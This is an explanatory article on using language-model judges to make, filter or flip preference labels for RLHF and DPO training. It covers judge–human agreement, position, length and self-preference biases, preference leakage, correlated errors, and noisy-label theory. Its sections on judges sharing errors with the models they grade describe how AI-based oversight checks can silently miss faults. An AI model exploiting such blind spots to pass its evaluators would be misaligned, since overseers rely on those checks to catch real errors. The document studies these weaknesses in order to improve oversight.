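# AI-assisted preference labelling under human oversight: where model-made curation helps and where it spreads errors

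## What preference labels are and where a model can help make them

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers collect these labels after a language model has learned to predict text, and usually after it has learned to imitate some good answers. They use the labels to train the model to give the kind of responses people favour. Hired annotators once made nearly all preference labels, but language models now make many of them, and also filter, correct and extend the labels people make. Whether this improves the data depends on which errors a model removes, which it adds, and whether the remaining human check could detect those changes.

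The labels come in preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Suppose a prompt asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. Response A is just "16:15". Response B explains the addition in four warm sentences but gets 16:05. An annotator who does the sum chooses A, but one near the end of a long shift may choose B because it looks like more effort. Choosing B by a misclick would be a random error, a wrong label unrelated to the content of the pair. If annotators keep choosing the longer response whether or not it is right, they are making a systematic error, which recurs with some feature of the pair, in this case length.

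Lambert stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" response need only be better than the alternatives shown, and that every response on offer may be wrong. Developers accept this because most people can tell a good answer from a bad one even if they couldn't write the good one themselves.

### From pairs to a trained model

Most methods for learning from pairs rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each response a score r and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

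P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.5, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

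A reward model learns these scores from preference pairs. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. With the scores above and A labelled as chosen, the loss is 0.31, and its gradient with respect to the score gap is proportional to 0.27, the probability the reward model gave to the opposite label. If the label is swapped, the loss rises to 1.31 and the gradient grows to 0.73, now in the wrong direction. A wrong label on this pair therefore produces a gradient almost three times as large as a correct one does, and twenty times as large if the gap is already 3.

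Random errors are tolerable because, when spread evenly over many pairs, they mostly shrink the gaps between scores without reversing them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) allows for them by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability of either choice from passing 95%. This assumption does not correct systematic errors. Zhao (2026) points out in a university lecture, *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, that if annotators favour length, the reward model will too.

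In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same formula can train the language model itself if the score of a response is defined as

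r = β · log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

where β is a constant. If β is 0.1 and training has so far doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the gap is 0.1 × log 4, about 0.14, and the implied preference is 0.53. Training continues from there, and it gives most weight to the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Once the model is any good, mislabelled pairs are likely to be among them. Zhao adds a practical worry, that DPO leaves no reward model to inspect, so a bias in the pairs is harder to find before it reaches the finished system.

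### From human comparisons to AI feedback

The modern method began outside language. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and trained agents on between 30 minutes and five hours of human judgement per task. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts, and its dataset of 64,832 human comparisons was released. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it for InstructGPT, OpenAI's general instruction-following model. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the reward model's training set covered some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so a contractor who misjudges one response can mislabel up to eight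 pairs.

The same year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with AI feedback, in the form of a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, each posed under one of 16 written principles. It mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human ones about helpfulness. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) then compared the two sources directly, with Google's PaLM 2 as the labeller (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). On summaries, human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model to a baseline without preference training 71% of the time, and preferred the human-feedback model to the same baseline 73% of the time. When they compared the two models with each other, they preferred each equally often. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to score 255,864 responses and published the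 result for anyone to train on. Lee and colleagues also tried mixing human and AI labels within one task and saw no gain over human labels alone, though they thought other set-ups might do better. Later work has returned to the idea. In SynPref-40M, a 2025 collection, human-verified labels guide model-made ones, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes new theory on combining plentiful, biased AI labels with a few good human ones. Lambert calls the balance of human and AI preference data in the leading laboratories' latest models unknown.

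### The jobs a model can take

A model can label pairs from scratch, filter or flip existing labels, choose which pairs go to people, or advise the person labelling. The person has different decisions to make in each case.

For labelling from scratch, the usual tool is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to say which of two responses is better. Lee and colleagues gave their judge instructions, a text and two candidate responses, then read off the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the order affected the judge's preference, which is one of several known biases in LLM judges. This produced a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 rate four responses together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written rationale for each rating. Labels like these,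 made by a model and usually guided by human labels, are called silver labels. People choose the judge, the wording and the criteria, but they don't label the individual pairs.

Filtering starts from labels that already exist. A model scores each pair, and the pipeline drops those where the score and label conflict or where the score gap is too small to trust. People set the threshold, and the remaining pairs keep their human labels, but no one has to review the discarded pairs. Filtering can lose useful data even when there is good reason to doubt the labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that labels given with low confidence were less useful than the rest, but keeping them was still better than dropping them. Leaving out annotators with poorer agreement records did not help either. Those filters date from 2020 and relied on human signals, so the results do not establish how well a strong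 model would filter, but they do suggest that noisy labels can still be useful.

Flipping means swapping the chosen and rejected responses of a pair whose label looks wrong. Suppose a model flags 1,000 human labels and 700 of them are wrong. Dropping them all loses 300 correct labels. Flipping them all produces 700 correct labels and 300 new errors. The model misjudged those 300 pairs, so they probably share whatever feature misled it. Flipping also replaces the person's judgment in the training set with the model's. People still set the rule for when a label may be flipped or, in a more cautious design, can veto each flip.

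When a model only chooses which pairs to label, people still make every judgement. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors and sent contractors the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. In some tasks this made the results worse. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, but its experiments use a large model in place of human annotators, so its results are evidence about pair selection and hardly any evidence about human oversight. Selection by disagreement misses the mistakes that all the predictors share, because the predictors agree on those pairs and so the pairs never reach a person. Errors are correlated when two labellers make them on the same pairs more often than chance would produce.

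Advice comes last, just before the person decides. A note that 14:40 plus 95 minutes makes 16:15 would help any annotator with the train example, but a fluent note in favour of response B could mislead one who was about to do the sum. Over-reliance means accepting a model's suggestion when it is wrong and the person would have done better alone. The result still counts as a gold label, which is a label where a person made or verified the final judgement, with or without tools. The label doesn't show how much of that judgement was the person's own.

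### Three kinds of human oversight

Because the jobs differ so much, "human oversight" can mean that people supply the standard, decide individual cases, or check samples afterwards.

*Constitutional AI* is close to a pure case of supplying the standard. Its 16 principles governed every harmlessness label, and the researchers admit they chose them in a fairly ad hoc way. People who write a standard learn how a model applies it only by looking at the output. Bai and colleagues saw that over-trained models' responses to harmful prompts were too harsh or included stock phrases assuring users that they were valued and cared for. The researchers then reworded some principles.

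Having people decide individual cases catches errors one pair at a time and takes the most labour. It is poor at catching mistakes that the annotators share, such as a preference for longer responses. Checking samples takes less labour. Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 random pairs, 100 of them from UltraFeedback, and compared their judgements with GPT-4's. A check of this size can estimate an overall rate but is poor at finding rare faults. A fault that affects 1 pair in 200 has about a 61% chance of not appearing among 100 random pairs. A stricter sample check uses an audit set, a group of pairs that people have labelled and that the builders keep out of training, prompting and filtering.

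### Agreement, chance and honest disagreement

The usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two labellers choose the same response. People agree less often than newcomers tend to expect. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement between the contractors who labelled their training data. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with their hired labellers 77% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. A model that matched a researcher on 75% of such pairs would do about as well as a second researcher.

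An agreement rate also includes luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Suppose a person and a judge label 100 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter response. The person chooses the longer one 80 times, the judge chooses it 90 times, and they agree on 78 pairs. If they had chosen at random at those same rates, they would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.15, which is poor even though they agree on 78% of pairs.

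However, the answer depends on how the analyst codes the choices. If the analyst records the same verdicts as "first shown" and "second shown", with the order randomised, chance agreement falls to about 50% and kappa rises to 0.56. The number of options also matters. GPT-4 agreed with Cui and colleagues' annotators only 59.7% of the time, but that comparison allowed ties, so random agreement was 33%. Correcting for chance gives about 0.40, compared with 0.46 for the 73% agreement among Stiennon's researchers, where chance was 50%, so most of the 13-point gap disappears. No version of kappa can distinguish two labellers who are both right from two who share a bias.

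Annotators can also disagree without anyone having made a mistake. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compares two pairs of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. Annotators were unanimous on one pair and split 11 to 11 on the other. In Bradley–Terry terms, the split pair has a gap of zero between the two summaries' scores, so a second annotator has an even chance of contradicting the first one's label.

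Some disagreement between annotators is error. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Agreement among researchers who had discussed a comparison reached about 95%, though discussion can also lead people to adopt the view of the most insistent colleague. Other disagreement comes from ambiguous prompts. In Zhao's example, "Tell me about Python", one annotator thinks the question is about a language and another thinks it is about a snake. People may also disagree because they want different things from an answer. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, but a single label isn't enough to tell which of these causes is at work. If a model drops every pair on which it disagrees with the annotator, it will remove both mistakes and minority preferences, and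 it will agree perfectly with the remaining data whichever it removed.

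## How model labels compare with human labels

The best-known comparison of model judges with people comes from MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts from 2023. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that strong judges such as GPT-4 matched human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time in that work. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support, reports that two people agreed with each other on about 81% of pairs where neither called a tie, and about 63% of the time when ties counted as a third answer. On pairs without ties, the strong judges of 2023 therefore agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

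### Agreement on different kinds of pair

LLM judges agree most closely with people when a written rule narrows the question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators each checked 30 responses for one named violation of a rubric. The LLM judge gave the same yes-or-no answer as the annotator in 86.7% of 180 comparisons (kappa 0.71), while annotators checking the same responses agreed with each other in 88.9% of 90 comparisons (kappa 0.76). These samples are too small to show whether the two rates differ. The annotators also judged single responses, and they only had to spot a fault, without deciding how much it mattered.

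*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with 288 people on 50 pairs of arguments about a ban on single-use plastics. Each person judged ten pairs, which gave almost 58 votes per pair. GPT-5-mini picked the majority's favourite on 72% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way because there were only 50 pairs. Individual people often miss the majority's choice too. When the researchers set aside one participant at a time and checked whether that person or the model agreed better with everyone else, the model did at least as well 84.1% of the time.

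Newer and stronger judges did much worse at predicting people's taste in ad placement. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The advertisement was marked as sponsored in 1,548 pairs and unmarked in another 1,548. People answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more smoothly and which they preferred overall, and could call a tie. Eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then predicted the human answers on a held-out part of the data. The best score was 48.1% for marked advertisements and 50.3% for unmarked ones, while guessing would give 33%.

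How bad the judges' scores are depends on how often two people would agree on a single pair. Ai and colleagues checked their human labels by comparing average preferences between two halves of the data, but they warn that this doesn't set an upper limit on a judge's score. As another comparison, they trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that had scored below all eight judges, on human labels from other conversations, and it reached 50.5% and 55.8%. The human labels therefore contained a pattern that the frontier judges had missed, worth at least five points on unmarked advertisements.

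*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 21 open-weight judges on 11,765 pairs from 17 public datasets. Kimi K3 matched the reference label most often, on 72.7% of pairs, compared with 71.6% for Gemma-4-31B and 69.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Size made little difference among the top judges. Qwen3.5-27B scored 70.8%, and its relative with 397 billion parameters scored 69.1%. Only about two-thirds of the reference labels came from people, and the rest came from benchmark keys and other models, so 72.7% isn't a rate of agreement with humans. It is close to the 72.6% at which InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other, and a little above the roughly 68% at which judge labels matched human votes in a relabelling of data from Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. These three figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different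 pairs, and scores are lower on harder pairs.

Agreement is harder to interpret when a pair calls for expertise. On 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues, the judge in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) gave the same label as the human majority 81.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64 over three possible labels. That is good by the standards above, but *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* notes that agreement varies with the expertise of the human raters. If a lay annotator and a judge both prefer fluent but mistaken advice, their agreement goes up. Repeatability can't replace agreement as a test of a judge either. The same paper describes a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

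When a pair has a checkable answer, it is better to compare model labels with that answer than with human labels. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), model judges marked free-text answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. In a multiple-choice version of the test, which could be marked against a key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. The judge had therefore passed far too many answers from both models and ranked them in the wrong order.

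### When judges see the same things and still disagree

Two judges can prefer different responses because they notice different things or because they weigh the same things differently. Cao and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They asked each judge which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth or factual accuracy. They used a separate call for each attribute and presented the responses in both orders.

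Overall, pairs of model judges chose the same winner 74.0% of the time. When they chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, excluding two very small models that gave erratic answers. For example, when comparing two answers about home workouts, eight judges preferred answer A and eleven preferred B, but all 19 rated B more specific, and all 18 with a stable opinion rated A more insightful. The pattern was similar among seven people who judged 23 cases, most of them chosen because models had disagreed about them. They agreed on the winner 62.1% of the time and on the attributes 92.3% of the time.

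Cao and colleagues then fitted weights that predict each judge's verdicts from its answers about each attribute. Correctness had less weight than following instructions for Gemma-4-31B, and less than empathy for the older Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the judges' own weights with weights fitted to each dataset's labels raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%. In the four judges tested with 256 labels per dataset, that number was enough to achieve roughly half to five-sixths of the gain.

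This is encouraging for anyone with few human labels, but the 85.9% overstates the judges' agreement. It counts only attribute answers that both judges repeated when the order changed, about 22% of the total. If "no clear difference" counts as an answer, agreement is lower on attributes (kappa 0.43) than on the overall winner (0.49). Agreement is also below average on factual attributes, where mistakes are serious and new weights can't correct them. Judges that chose different winners agreed on 91.5% of comparisons about harmfulness, but on only 66.0% of those about whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% of those about factual accuracy.

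### People are inconsistent too

Human labels are themselves an unreliable standard. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, with two students per pair. The two students gave the same answer (A, B or neither) on 59% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.40. At another time, the same students rated each response on its own from 1 to 5. The preferences implied by those ratings matched the students' own direct choices only 60% of the time, so changing the task format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. Most of the mismatches involved a "neither", and outright reversals made up 12%.

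The students also disagreed on different pairs when the format changed. Only about a quarter of the pairs that were ambiguous in one format were ambiguous in the other, so a pair's difficulty depends partly on the format.

Dsouza and Kovatchev then labelled the pairs with eight language models of up to 8 billion parameters, taking the response with the lower surprisal in context as each model's preference. The models they compared agreed strongly with each other, with kappas of 0.75 or more, but only moderately with the students. The pairs that divided the models and the pairs that divided the students overlapped by less than 7%. A developer who dropped the pairs on which these models disagreed would therefore keep nearly all the pairs that divided the students. These were small models, and few pipelines now label by surprisal, so the mismatch may differ in size for current judges. Simple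 prompting did no better, however. Labels from three of the four models tested that way correlated with the human labels at only 0.2 to 0.25, and the smallest model's labels did not correlate with them.

Goel and colleagues cite earlier research that found some human annotators share the model judges' bias towards long answers or answers in a certain position. When a judge and a tired annotator disagree about a long, wrong answer, the judge's label may therefore be the better one.

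### Response order

Lee and colleagues ran each pair in both orders to average out the order effect, which also shows how large the effect is. When the responses are swapped, a consistent judge switches its answer between A and B and keeps its ties. The eight judges that Ai and colleagues tested were inconsistent on 31.4% of comparisons on average, and the best of them on 24.4%. Those pairs contained almost identical text, so position could easily influence the choice. Small models can also be inconsistent on more distinct pairs. In the attribute comparisons by Cao and colleagues, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B chose the second option about 80% of the time.

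Annotators can choose the first response more often than the second without being influenced by the order. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study preferred the first response in 43% of cases and the second in 37%. But they had also rated the first responses higher when they saw each response alone, so the first responses were probably a little better.

The harm from position bias depends on how a pipeline orders its pairs. Suppose a judge picks the first response on 30% of pairs regardless of content. With the order randomised, the judge mislabels about half of those pairs, which adds about 15 percentage points of random error. If a filter always shows the human-chosen response first, the judge confirms the human label on all of those pairs, including the wrong labels, which inflates its measured agreement with humans. Judging each pair in both orders and setting aside those where the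 preferred response changes catches this bias, but takes twice as many judgements. It also removes many close pairs, some of which a person could have decided.

### Length and format

Longer answers often contain more information, so whether preferring them is an error depends on the standard. Cao and colleagues found that the longer response tended to win in Nectar, a dataset with AI-made labels, and tended to lose in another dataset whose labels came from benchmark answers. A judge that treats length the same way in both datasets will make systematic errors on at least one of them. The simplest test for length bias is to count how often the longer response wins among pairs that people consider equally good. A stricter test changes the form of a response without changing its content.

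Ai and colleagues' advertisements come close to that stricter test, because only the placement changes, apart from small adjustments to the wording. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with ties to the choices, which gave each of four positions a share of preference, with the shares adding up to 1. People liked unmarked advertisements best late in the answer (0.352) and gave the very end 0.281. They preferred advertisements marked as sponsored at the end (0.364). Claude Opus 4.6 gave the end 0.688 for unmarked advertisements and 0.846 for marked ones. Every other judge also ranked the end first in both conditions, except for Mistral Large 3 with unmarked advertisements. A system trained on these judges' labels would learn to put unmarked advertisements at the very end, although people preferred them slightly earlier.

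### Preference for a judge's own output and for similar models

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* summarises earlier work which found that LLM judges can recognise their own text and tend to favour it. Later research traced part of this preference to familiarity, with judges favouring text they can easily predict, whichever model wrote it. Using a different judge from the same model family would therefore not fully fix this, and using one from another company might not either.

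Goel and colleagues tested this by measuring how similar two models are in their mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance alone, so the measure, called CAPA, corrects for accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected from accuracy) / (1 − agreement expected from accuracy)

The observed term is the probability that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. The expected term is the agreement between two unrelated models with the same accuracy. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy would predict, and 1 means they always give the same answer. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it calculates expected agreement from each model's accuracy, so agreement above that level reflects shared mistakes.

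Nine judges then marked answers from 39 models. They gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks are deserved, because good models tend to resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Squaring those figures suggests that similarity accounts for roughly 12% to 42% of the remaining variation in marks. The link was generally weaker for the larger judges. Goel and colleagues stress that they can't say that similarity causes the higher marks, because no one knows how to make a model less similar without also making it worse.

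### Preference leakage

A model can also pick up a judge's preferences through training and then receive higher scores from that judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

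For any two students, the leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the rates it gets from the two teachers:

leakage = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

The final score is the mean of the two students' leakage. If a student wins 60% of contests judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other teacher, its average is 50% and its leakage is 20%. With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The near-zero score could mean either that neither judge was biased or that both had the same bias, because the formula only compares the judges with each other.

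Leakage shrank as the link between teacher and judge weakened. In the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison, it fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series, and to 2.8% when the judge came from an older series. It was about 19% to 22% when the judge's preferences reached the student through an intermediate model trained on the judge's answers. Leakage also fell roughly in proportion to the amount of other training data mixed in, and Li and colleagues found no threshold at which it disappeared.

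Those students had learned to imitate their teachers' text. Preference labelling gives a model less to copy. In the closest test to it, which used DPO, the teachers only labelled pairs of responses, and the students trained on those labels. Leakage was much smaller, at 5.2%. If two students were otherwise evenly matched, each would win about 53% of the time when its own teacher judged and 47% when the other teacher did. That is still enough to change the order of two closely matched models.

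Much of the bias comes from style. When Li and colleagues used another model to remove the responses' stylistic habits while keeping their content, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting reduced it to 9.8%. The judges could hardly tell which responses came from their own students, and GPT-4o was right 52% of the time when comparing two responses. The responses did contain identifying traces, because a small classifier trained for the task identified which of the three students wrote a response with 82.4% accuracy.

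Telling GPT-4 not to favour responses from related models didn't reduce its bias. On human-labelled pairs that included such a response, Li and colleagues compared how often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related response with how often it wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points at the start, 18.3 after a warning in the prompt, and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned step by step. Adjusting its scores with a held-out set cut the difference to 7.3. In a curation pipeline, the model that labels the data therefore shouldn't also judge whether training on it worked.

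### Errors that models share

A model judge can also miss a factual error because it shares the error. If a response gives the wrong year for a treaty, and the judge learned the same wrong year from similar training text, the judge will mark the answer as correct, and so will any other judge that learned it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes on multiple-choice questions, where shared mistakes are easy to count. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

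Models from the same company or with the same architecture overlapped more in their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they had no known connection. Kim and colleagues estimate that, on the 71-model leaderboard, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would share a wrong answer about 74% of the time. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers.

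Part of this overlap could arise without any shared flaw in the models. If the answer key is wrong, the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the right answer, and some wrong options are more plausible than others. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficult questions explained the trend and found only slightly more overlap on them. Neither study rules out every such cause, and multiple-choice exams differ considerably from preference pairs, but the two studies reached the same conclusion using different measures.

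When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, the scores overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the marking model counted as correct. This inflation was often larger for models from the same company as the marking model. The scores also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks on questions that they got right and the marking model got wrong. A judge model used to filter preference labels could cause the same harm by discarding correct human labels on pairs that it gets wrong.

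Model judges show a similar excess of agreement on preference pairs. The judges in *JudgeProfile* matched the reference labels about 66% of the time on average. If their errors were unrelated, two judges would agree on roughly 55% of pairs, but they agreed on 74%. Some of the excess must come from wrong reference labels and from pairs that are easy for every judge, so not all of it is shared error.

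A panel of judges helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time would reach about 90% by majority vote if their errors were independent, but would stay at 80% if they always erred together. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which several small judges from different families tracked human raters better than one large judge did. But choosing judges that often disagree isn't enough. The eight judges of the advertisement pairs had an average kappa of only about 0.4 with each other, yet their majority vote still did worse than the small model trained on human labels. Nearly all of them favoured the end position, and voting cancels out individual disagreements but not a bias that most judges share. A unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that a label is right unless someone has also checked some unanimous pairs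 by hand.

Similarity between models matters for training as well as for judging. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The stronger model gained more on tasks where its mistakes differed from those of its labeller. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. When the two models make the same mistakes, the labels mostly repeat errors the stronger model already makes, so it has less to learn from them.

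### Whose preferences the judge predicts

A pooled agreement rate can hide a group whose preferences the judge barely predicts. Suppose a judge agrees 78% of the time with the majority, who make up 90% of annotators, and 50% of the time, which is chance, with the remaining 10%. The pooled rate is 75.2%, less than three points below the rate for the majority alone. An audit of 400 pairs would contain about 40 labelled by the smaller group, and the agreement rate on those 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. To find the problem, a developer has to recruit enough annotators from that group and report their results separately.

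OpinionQA, a 2023 study cited by Cao and colleagues, gives reason to expect such gaps. It found that language models represent human viewpoints unevenly. But the study concerned opinions, and a model that reproduces a group's opinions badly might still predict which of two recipes the group would prefer. The risk is greatest where the choice depends on manners, humour, religion or how blunt an answer should be, because there is no answer key to check the labels against.

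The human annotators in a comparison can be unrepresentative too. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators were all graduate students on one computer science course, so a judge that matched them perfectly would have learned those students' preferences. Dsouza and Kovatchev also cite research for the claim that pooling preference data favours the majority's opinion, which happens even when people provide every label. Using a model can make this worse, because it replaces many annotators who differ from one another with one set of priorities applied to every pair.

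The reweighting that Cao and colleagues tried suggests a partial remedy, since a few hundred labels were enough to move a judge towards a dataset's standard. The same method could in principle fit separate weights for different groups, but they tested it on datasets, not groups of people. It would fail where a judge misreads what a group finds polite or funny, and someone would still have to decide which group's weights to use for a given prompt.

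## What theory says about filtering labels with a model

A filter can raise the share of correct labels and still leave the most harmful errors in place. This follows from simple probability, because a judge is best at catching random errors, which do less damage than systematic ones.

### Random error and systematic error

Let P be the probability that a careful annotator prefers response A to response B. Suppose that random errors such as misclicks reverse the label with probability ε, the flip rate. A is then recorded as the winner if the annotator preferred A and nothing went wrong, or preferred B and misclicked:

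observed preference = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

If P is 0.8 and ε is 0.2, the observed preference is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. A's lead over an even split shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18, but A stays ahead, as does the preferred option in every pair when ε is below 0.5. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 they favour the less preferred option. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, which corresponds to ε = 0.05 because a random answer is right half the time.

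The price of random error is extra data. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied a simplified language model trained on n pairs with d adjustable parameters. They proved that its shortfall from the best possible model grows no faster than √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε). To cancel the effect of ε, a developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4. These are rough guides, because the result is an upper limit. It also applies to a corrected loss:

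corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label − ε × loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

The earlier pair has a loss of 0.31 under the right label and 1.31 under the wrong one. At ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.02 for the right label and 1.65 for the wrong one. The right label appears 80% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as with clean data. The developer has to know ε for this correction to work, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it on held-out data.

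Systematic error violates the assumption that one ε fits every pair. Suppose one pair in ten has a short correct answer and a long wrong one, and annotators reverse the true preference on 70% of these pairs and on 10% of the others. The average flip rate is only 16%. But if careful annotators would prefer the short answer with probability 0.8, the observed preference for it is 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. The preference is reversed for the whole class of pairs, so a reward model that fits the labels well will learn to prefer long wrong answers.

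More data of the same kind makes this worse. The estimate of 0.38 has a margin of error of about 10 points with 100 such pairs and about 1 point with 10,000, so the reward model learns the wrong order with more confidence. The corrected loss makes the estimate worse too. Given the average flip rate of 16%, it corrects the observed 0.38 to (0.38 − 0.16) / 0.68 = 0.32, which is even further from the true preference of 0.8.

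*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate vary from pair to pair, and proves that a loss corrected with the right rates has the same optimum as the loss on clean data, but finding those rates is hard. The paper's guarantee of fast convergence assumes that training starts from a model that already reflects the true preferences, and a reward model that has learned to favour length does not. The labels alone can't show whether they were flipped, because an observed 0.38 could also mean that people do prefer the long answers. Someone has to check such pairs by a more reliable method.

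### Keeping only the labels a judge agrees with

The simplest filter has a judge label every pair and keeps the original label if the judge agrees. Suppose that 75% of the original labels are right and that the judge is right 80% of the time. Each pair has only two responses, so when the original label and the judge are both wrong, they agree and the filter keeps the wrong label.

If the original label and the judge make independent errors, both are wrong on 25% × 20% = 5% of pairs. If their accuracies stay the same but both are wrong on 15% of pairs, then only the original label is wrong on 25% − 15% = 10% of pairs, only the judge is wrong on 20% − 15% = 5%, and both are right on the remaining 70%.

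| Out of 100 pairs | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75% × 80% = 60 | 70 |
| Only the original label wrong | 25% × 80% = 20 | 10 |
| Only the judge wrong | 75% × 20% = 15 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 25% × 20% = 5 | 15 |
| Pairs kept | 60 + 5 = 65 | 70 + 15 = 85 |
| Kept labels that are right | 60 / 65 = 92% | 70 / 85 = 82% |
| Wrong labels caught | 20 / 25 = 80% | 10 / 25 = 40% |
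| Disputed labels that flipping would correct | 20 / 35 = 57% | 10 / 15 = 67% |

The filter works well when the two labellers' errors are independent. It raises accuracy from 75% to 92%, though it discards 35 pairs, 15 of which had correct labels. When the labellers share errors, the filter misses most of the wrong labels, even though neither labeller is less accurate. The agreement rate also rises from 65% to 85%, so a developer who judged the filter by agreement would prefer the case where it works less well.

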